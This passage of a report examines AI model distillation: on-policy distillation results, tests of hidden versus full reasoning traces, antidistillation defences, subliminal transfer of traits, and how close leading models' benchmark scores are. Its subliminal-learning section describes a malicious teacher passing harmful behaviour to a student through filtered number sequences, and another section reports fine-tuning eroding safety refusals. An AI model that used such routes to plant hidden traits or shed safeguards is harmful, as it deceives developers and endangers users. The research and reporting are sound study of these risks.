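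These gains come mostly from mathematics, science questions and programming, where a program can check the answer. They are weak evidence that students improve at factual recall, where the 2023 students did badly, because longer reasoning cannot supply a date or name the student never learned.

### Copying first, correction afterwards

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has the best-known comparison between copying a teacher's text and on-policy distillation. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The team first trained the student on text the teacher had written, then continued training two copies of it separately, one with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation.

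| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 55.0% | 42.8% | not given |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

The student that scored 74.4% had first reached 55.0% by copying the teacher's outputs, and then gained another 19 points through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrected it. The two scores are often quoted as if they came from competing methods. These scores don't show how well on-policy distillation would have worked alone. Comparing it with reinforcement learning is fairer, because both started from the same student. On-policy distillation scored higher and used about a tenth of the computing time.

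Qwen's developers also measured how often at least one of 64 attempts at a question was right, which indicates the best a model can do. On AIME 2024, the student scored 90.0% after it was trained to copy the teacher's outputs. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 80.0%, even though the average attempt improved, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning made the student more reliable on a narrower range of questions, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities appears to have preserved more approaches.

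The 1,800 hours do not include the work of creating the teacher, which the same company had already done. Qwen's team could also read the teacher's probabilities, unlike most API customers. The experiment is therefore a good measure of what a company can gain from its own larger model, but it probably overstates what a rival could gain by distilling that model.

### Full traces against summaries

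In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of how much worse a student performs when it is trained on summaries of its teacher's traces instead of the full traces. Both companies sell access to models whose traces they hide and cited their results to justify hiding them, so they had an interest in finding a large difference.

Anthropic published its test with *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post from 12 October. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the teacher was Claude Opus 4.8 and the measure was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A student trained on the full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of them scored 71.8%. The difference of 8.6 points is 43 problems, too many to dismiss as chance variation between similar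 models.

The student trained on summaries nevertheless solved almost nine problems for every ten solved by the student trained on full traces. Summaries evidently provided much of the benefit of full traces, but the share depends on the student's score before training, which the paper does not give. If the untrained student would have scored 30%, the summaries provided 42 of the 50 points that full traces provided, or more than four-fifths. If it would have scored 60%, they provided 12 of 20, or three-fifths. The summaries would have been nearly worthless only if the student had started close to 70%.

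The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, adds some doubt. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the company stopped using it in February 2026 because some of its checks were faulty and material from it had leaked into models' training data. Both students faced the same faults, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score. But a teacher that had seen some of the solutions in its own training might repeat parts of them in its reasoning, and a full trace would pass on more of them than a summary.

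OpenAI's test is more informative because it measured the students at several points. The company described it on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, and the scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The teacher, a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, worked through programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries that customers see and the other on the full traces, and both then received light reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

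OpenAI then gave both students two security tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can take advantage of known flaws in software such as the components of web browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is a second test of security work. With the largest allowance for reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count, the scores were:

| Test | Training so far | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
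|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Copying only | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | With reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Copying only | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | With reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

The student trained on full traces scored higher than the student trained on summaries on both tests, both straight after copying and after light reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, the summary student could do almost nothing after copying, scoring about a ninth as much as the other student, but reinforcement learning raised it to four-fifths of the other student's score. On ExploitBench, the same training widened the gap in points and left the ratio between the scores roughly unchanged. Judging only by scores straight after copying would therefore have greatly overstated the value of hidden traces on SEC-bench Pro.

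Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that reinforcement learning after distillation can recover much of the reasoning ability that students fail to gain when the teacher's reasoning traces are altered or hidden.

One result in OpenAI's test, however, favored summaries over full traces. When the company limited the students to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the one trained on full traces. The first had probably learned to reason briefly, while the second had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Full traces could even be the worse training material for a developer who wants a fast, inexpensive model.

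OpenAI concluded that traces of permitted work can teach skills that go well beyond that work, since the teacher's tasks were defensive and ExploitBench tests attacks. According to 日本時事新聞, the company plans to repeat the test with other students and training procedures. Results from one starting model may not hold for a much stronger or weaker student. The news report does not give the starting model's own scores, so here too the teacher's total contribution is unknown.

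Neither company's test establishes how much rivals have gained. A real developer would combine a teacher's text with its own data and use far more reinforcement learning than the "light" amount in OpenAI's test, and these additions might shrink or increase the benefit of better starting text.

### When the teacher's text teaches less

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning examples. In some of them, they kept the questions the same and changed the model that answered them. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 did, although R1 scored higher on the project's target benchmarks. This may be a case of the capacity gap, where a stronger teacher produces a weaker student. The students were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of teachers might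 be different for a large one.

Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a teacher, and a student's success does not show that its teacher was the best model on the market. The experiment also gives some support to Lambert's reports of teachers whose outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. A text can be correct, clear and useful to a reader, but its length or the size of its steps may still suit a particular student badly.

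Some researchers alter a teacher's text to hinder or detect distillation. Antidistillation sampling slightly changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token, favouring tokens that would worsen a student trained on the text. This lowers the teacher's accuracy a little and the student's considerably more. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), instead rewrite the trace after the teacher has produced it, both to make it less useful for training and to leave a mark that the owner can later look for in a suspected student.

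This can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' finding that traces ending in a wrong answer do almost no harm, if what matters is how one step leads to the next. A wrong sum leaves the order of the reasoning intact, but many small changes in wording and sequence can disturb it without a reader noticing. The number of tokens or exchanges is therefore a poor measure by itself of what students gain, since two developers could collect the same number of answers from the same teacher and get quite different students.

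### Traits that pass without appearing in the text

The experiments above measured abilities that a developer wants. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

Researchers told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers in the required format, trained a student on the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal. For GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to more than 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no such change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example from the same type of experiment with cats, in which the student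 takes on the manner as well as the preference, answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student trained on the remaining sequences gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the comparison students almost never did.

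The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally disappeared when they did not. This matters a great deal for disputes between companies. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no effect on a Qwen student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to the two models starting from the same initial weights.

Giving the teacher a trait shifts its behaviour in the same way as a small change to its weights would, and that change slightly affects everything the model writes, including numbers. If the student has the same weights as the teacher had before the change, the easiest way for it to reproduce the altered numbers is to make a similar change, which also gives it the trait. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small training step. When the two models start from the same weights, copying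 any of the teacher's outputs in that step cannot move the student away from the teacher. A student with different weights needs a different adjustment to reproduce the same numbers, so it does not acquire the trait.

The effect also appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits in the usual way. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only on images of random noise, learning to match extra teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A student with different initial weights learned nothing useful.

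Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer who adjusts all the weights may see much less of the effect. The explanation would not cover the digit network, which was trained without LoRA. Outsiders also cannot check it for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. But the effect has also appeared in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B.

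Subliminal learning is a real risk for a company that distils its own models, because the teacher and student often descend from one base model. Filtering the text would not catch the problem. The risk is much smaller for a company that trains on a competitor's outputs, because the two companies normally pre-train their models separately. For the same reason, subliminal learning is a poor explanation of resemblances between, say, a Claude model and a GPT model. Habits that are visible in the text, such as favourite phrases, can pass to any student that copies them, even without a shared base model.

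### Safeguards and censorship

American developers often argue that a distilled model gets its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) called models built by "illicit distillation" unlikely to retain the safeguards that keep people from using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it offers no experiment to support this. In October, Anthropic made the more modest claim that companies had in practice released such models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. This describes what certain companies did, and a company can neglect safeguards for reasons unrelated to distillation.

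There is still good reason to expect students to lose some protections, because a commercial model's protections are partly outside the model. OpenAI, for instance, runs separate classifiers that examine requests and answers, and a student can't acquire these by training on the model's text. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could pass to a student, but only if the training text contains refusals. A developer collecting programming solutions would have few refusals, and most pipelines remove those as useless examples.

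Distillation can even weaken safeguards the student already had. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on the Alpaca collection of an OpenAI model's answers to ordinary instructions. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, although nobody had put anything dangerous in the training text. Training on consistently helpful answers seems to have been enough to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. The researchers found the same tendency with a collection of instructions that people had written, so the cause was the further training rather than the use of a teacher's outputs.

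Student models can also learn a teacher's caution. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the students learned ChatGPT's restraint about toxic language, along with the rest of its style, from the answers they imitated. The experiment measured offensive text and did not test requests for dangerous instructions, so it provides little evidence that students would refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

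The same logic applies to traits a developer doesn't want. Some American officials and companies worry that a student will adopt a Chinese teacher's political censorship. CTGT, which sells AI systems to financial firms, tested this in July 2026 and published the data. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026), Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as the student, with financial reasoning as the subject. They measured censorship with 76 pairs of questions, each with one question that is sensitive in China and a comparable one that is not.

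The teacher was 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions than on the matched ones. Every student trained on its outputs stayed at the level of the original American model, although its financial reasoning improved. This agrees with what Cloud and colleagues found about teachers and students from different base models. But the training text was about finance, where the teacher rarely had reason to avoid a political subject. Training a student on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history would be a much harder test.

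Yu and colleagues also found that a student trained on its own outputs scored the same in financial reasoning as one trained on DeepSeek's. The gain in that subject apparently came from extra practice on suitable problems, and the more advanced teacher added no measurable benefit on the benchmark. Without the self-taught student for comparison, an experimenter would have credited the whole improvement to DeepSeek.

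## How close leading models' scores are, and whether they show a ceiling

Finished commercial models have no self-taught counterpart to compare them with, so people argue from their scores instead. By November 2026 the top scores were very close. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

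Whether five points is a large gain, and whether a tie means much, depends on how the index works.

### How many tests become one number

Epoch's method, item response theory, comes from education, where it lets researchers compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

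expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* and similar reports give other models' scores on this scale.

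Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The first two rows below come from Epoch, and the last two apply the formula to more recent scores.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98.0% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A ten-point difference in capability corresponds to a difference of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI at the start of that range and less than 2 at the end. The leading models of late 2026 therefore all score nearly the same on a benchmark that separated models very well in 2025. An index avoids this by adding harder tests, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the shared scale connects old tests to new ones.

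Epoch publishes a 90% range for each score. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. The ranges overlap, so the data did not settle which model was better. Published scores can also shift by a few points, because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. That is probably why GPT-6 Astra has 169 in the November newsletter but 166 in Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. This three-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models.

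The conditions of a test can matter even more. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depending on the software that connected it to the test. Refusals can also affect scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked some test questions, so evaluators had to count them as failures or let an older Claude model answer. In one evaluation, the older model took over on about 8% of tasks.

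The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its index more simply, as a weighted average of nine tests. The tests are grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and each group gets a quarter of the weight. Some of the tests are small, including a science test with 70 tasks that counts for 15% of the index. If a model solves about half of those tasks, chance in which tasks the designers chose gives a typical error of about 6 points on that test, or 0.9 on the index. The same rough calculation for all nine tests together gives an error of a little under 2 points on the index. The error in a comparison between two models is smaller, because both attempt the same tasks.

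The two indices sometimes disagree, so whether one company leads or two are level depends partly on the index used. Lee's analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, which put OpenAI ahead. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61, five points behind Fable 5.1.

### How large the gaps are

On 1 September 2026, the best models of eight developers were within 7.3 points of each other on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had 162.5 and OpenAI 161.7, followed by Moonshot with 157.3, Google with 157.1, Alibaba with 156.4, xAI with 156.2, and DeepSeek and Meta with 155.2 each. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7.3 points is about six months of progress.

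Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its AI Index, reports that the gap between the first and tenth models on the voting site Arena fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year, and that the gap between the top two fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts the top 15 models within about 46 points of each other, or 3% of the leader's score, so the tenth model was at most about 3% behind.

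These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena's scale has no true zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, no vote would change, but every percentage gap would shrink. What the ratings do predict is how often voters will prefer one model to another:

share of votes for the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The table applies this formula to the gaps in the 2026 edition.

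| Comparison on Arena | Date | Gap in points | Expected share for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and fourth companies | Early 2025 | 97 | 64% |
| First and fourth companies | March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
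| Best American and best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best American and best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

Ranking models rather than companies makes the field look more crowded than it is. Of the top 15 models in March 2026, five came from Anthropic, four from Google, three from xAI and two from OpenAI. Several were versions of the same model with different settings. A company that lists four versions of its best model fills four places near the top, which narrows the gap between first and tenth place even if no competitor has improved.

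The gap between open-weight and closed models nearly disappeared in 2024 and then widened again. Stanford HAI attributes the widening to new closed models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before they answer.

Chinese models' lag looks different when measured in time. Epoch fitted a straight line to the record scores since September 2024, so we can find the date when the line passed any later model's score.

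| Chinese model | Released | Score | When the line passed that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5 months |

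Each lag is uncertain by about two months either way. Kimi K3's range of 154.7 to 159.7 corresponds to a lag of three to seven months. Even so, the Chinese models were clearly behind for most of 2025 and 2026, and none of the 13 record-setting models on Epoch's list from September 2024 to June 2026 was Chinese. Scores cannot show how much of China's progress came from distilling American models.

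### What each reading predicts

The three interpretations of similar scores lead to different expectations about the best score, the models that trail it, and the models' weaknesses. The shared-data row below covers only copying from competitors, because nearly all developers train on much the same public text.

| Reading | Best score over time | Developers behind the leader | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
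| Ceiling | Flat, or rising ever more slowly | Catch up and stay level | Could be alike or different |
| Shared data, through copying | Rises as long as the leader improves | Trail their teachers, and fall back when they lose access | Resemble the teacher's |
| Common recipe | Rises | Keep pace, with the lead changing hands | Differ between companies |

The first column is the easiest to check. The others are harder because a follower that trails by five months may be copying or may have fewer chips. Testing whether followers fall back would also require knowing when they lost access to a teacher.

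### The case for a ceiling

Few specialists claim that AI as a whole has stopped improving. A more common argument is that one source of progress has run out, or that the leaders will stay roughly equal. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Developers can buy more chips, but they all draw on the same limited supply of good human text. If that supply limits progress, companies with very different budgets should reach about the same level.

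A May 2025 investment commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) described near-parity among the top systems and predicted that competition would move to cost and user experience. It also described great progress in reasoning, so its argument was more about the leaders' advantage over each other than about a limit on AI.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave sceptics new support. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's main index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI charged two and a half times as much for Astra. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that two independent testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, had found no major advance. If a company with OpenAI's resources can release a new generation of model that scores no higher than the last, a limit is at least a reasonable guess.

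But Claude Fable 5.1 was five points higher on the same index at the time, so GPT-6 Astra's score was not a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra also scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's separate coding index, using about a third as many tokens. Part of the new generation's improvement was in efficiency, which the main score doesn't measure. On Epoch's index, which uses different tests, GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

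Scores over a longer period are harder to reconcile with a ceiling. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released by June 2026, projected a best score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, the top of that range. Some of the 6-point difference may come from refitting the index, as with GPT-6 Astra's rise from 166 to 169, but even without that effect the best score would be on or above the trend line. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that.

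Sutskever's narrower claim fits the data better. Epoch found that models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Progress sped up when developers began training models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning. The older method may well have been reaching diminishing returns just as reasoning training was starting, so a forecast based only on the older method would have wrongly predicted a plateau.

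The best score has stalled before and then risen again. GPT-4's record of 126.2 stood from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Competitors caught up during that time, as would be expected if scores were nearing a ceiling, but over the next 33 months the best score rose by more than 47 points.

### When a test runs out

Models' scores on a benchmark bunch up as they approach the highest possible score, which researchers call saturation. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how fast this can happen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Even a much stronger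 model could gain at most two more points on that tier.

Faulty questions lower the limit further. If the checks for one task in twenty reject correct solutions, a perfect model can score only 95%, and several very good models will cluster just below that. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in Anthropic's test of summaries, partly because of such faults. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter, the best score on that benchmark rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human level in a year.

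Saturation also affects comparisons between countries. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 31.6 to 3.7. The report lists both tests as saturated. On MMMU, a newer test that combines text and images, the gap fell only from 13.5 to 8.1. Chinese models did improve, but some of the apparent convergence came from tests on which the American models had little room left to raise their scores.

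Models are still making large gains on harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer model could use tools and some of the questions may have entered training data since the exam was published. Neither effect is likely to explain most of the 66-point gain.

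The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted as the time a skilled person would need. This measure has no upper limit. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If developers were close to a ceiling, the doubling time would be getting longer.

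The leading models also have a lot of room to improve. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Researchers may yet find a limit on what these methods can achieve, but the models of late 2026 are clustered well below the level needed for the tasks people want them to do.

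### Close scores from staggered releases

Leading models can have similar scores without a ceiling or copying. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a lab that is three months behind trails by 3.5 points, which is about Epoch's margin of error for a single model.

Suppose four labs improve at this rate and each releases a new model every four months, with one release each month. Each new model takes the lead and keeps it until the next lab's release a month later. The gap between the newest and the oldest of the four models is always three months of progress, or 3.5 points. The rankings would show four companies nearly tied and regularly trading places, even though none of them had slowed down or learned anything from the others.

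The actual records were split less evenly among companies. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 between September 2024 and June 2026, Google set two and Anthropic set one. A new record came about every 53 days on average, and each beat the last by about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either score.

How close two models look also depends on the scale. On METR's measure, if task length doubles every 3.6 months, a lab three months behind a leader that can do 27-hour tasks would reach about 15 hours (27 · 2^(−3/3.6) ≈ 15). The same delay looks like a 2% gap on Epoch's index, but it nearly halves the length of task the model can handle. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only the index may think the two models are interchangeable.

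The calculation assumes that all the labs improve at the same rate, which needs explaining. A lab that gained 10 points a year instead of 14 would fall another 4 points behind each year, yet eight developers with very different budgets have stayed within about half a year of each other. They might be using similar methods, or the followers might be learning from the leaders' outputs. The calculation shows that scores could be this close without a ceiling, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

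OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in February, so four companies had such models within six months. They may have used a common method, since methods can spread that quickly through papers, departing staff and the demonstration that something works. Some of the followers could also have trained on o1's answers. The release dates fit both explanations equally well.

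### Similar totals, different weaknesses

An average score can hide large differences between models, and some of the largest are in what they do when they don't know the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. The firm reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

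On 100 questions that neither model could answer, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 59 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about 4. For a lawyer or a doctor, that difference might matter more than anything else about the two models. But the guessing rate makes up only 5% of the firm's index, so the 55-point difference changes the total by less than 3 points.

The strengths of leading models differ too. In Lee's analysis of Epoch's data, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Two groups found this pattern with different tests, so it is probably a lasting trait of OpenAI's models in this period.

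The spread also varies with the kind of task. In early 2026 the top 15 models were within about 4 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can use outside software correctly, the top 15 were spread over 21 points.

If leading models score alike because their developers use similar training recipes, we would expect similar totals with different weaknesses. That pattern is harder to explain if the leaders mostly copy each other, because a model trained mainly on GPT-6.2 Astra's answers would tend to guess as Astra does. This evidence is limited, because a developer can train a model to decline more often late in the process, which would hide any earlier resemblance. Checking whether models fail on the same questions is a more direct test than comparing how often they fail.

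### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and they can train for them. They collect or write similar problems, reward the model for solving them, and check their progress against the published test. If every company does this with the same ten tests, their scores on those tests will converge even if their models perform differently on other tasks. Developers can do this without a competitor's outputs, although a competitor's model is a convenient source of practice problems and solutions.

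Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter describes criticism of Meta for tuning special versions of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, and perhaps for training on test material. Meta disputed this. The chapter also cites a 2025 analysis that found that more data in the style of Arena's conversations improved a model's results on tests based on Arena. A company with more of that data can therefore climb the ranking without a matching gain in general ability.

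Some evaluators try to prevent this. Artificial Analysis keeps parts of its index private, including 657 office-automation tasks that developers have not seen. It also retires tests that have become too easy, a practice that *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes for an earlier version. Private and recent tests should give a fairer picture of the gaps, since developers have not had time to prepare for them. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for faults, and scores from before and after a change of tests are not comparable.

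When developers target public tests, scores become a worse guide to distillation. A follower may look closer to the leader than it is because it prepared for the same tests. Its scores may also understate what it learned from a teacher, if it gained a lot in areas that no popular test covers.

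## Whether models make the same mistakes

A benchmark total records how many questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right may have missed the same 20 questions or two entirely different sets of 20. Equal totals are therefore weak evidence about whether two models have a common origin.

Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a connection between two models than shared right answers, because any good model will find most of the right ones. A question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so when two models keep giving the same wrong answers, there is probably a common cause. It may be a teacher model, but it may also be the same web pages, badly written questions or mistakes that are easy to make.

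### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It asks how often two models are right together or wrong together, beyond what their accuracies predict. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, then

expected agreement = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂)

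error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 80%, both are wrong on 10%, and their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. This measure is 0 for models whose errors are unrelated and 1 for models that get exactly the same questions right and wrong. Correcting for chance matters most for strong models, since two unrelated models that are each 95% right would agree on more than 90% of questions.

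Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct both faults with a measure they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products:

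observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)

This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement becomes

P₁ · P₂ + (1 − P₁) · (1 − P₂) · average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match if models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The final score uses the same fraction as error consistency.

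In the example, suppose every question has four options and both models are certain of their answers. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. Error consistency is 0.375 in every row below, but CAPA depends on how often the models gave the same answer to the 10 questions they both got wrong.

| Same wrong answer on those 10 questions | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 0.42 |
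| 6 times in 10 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| One time in 3 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure this more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They take only the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On questions with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

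### Results on multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Every pair on the second leaderboard agreed more often than expected by chance.

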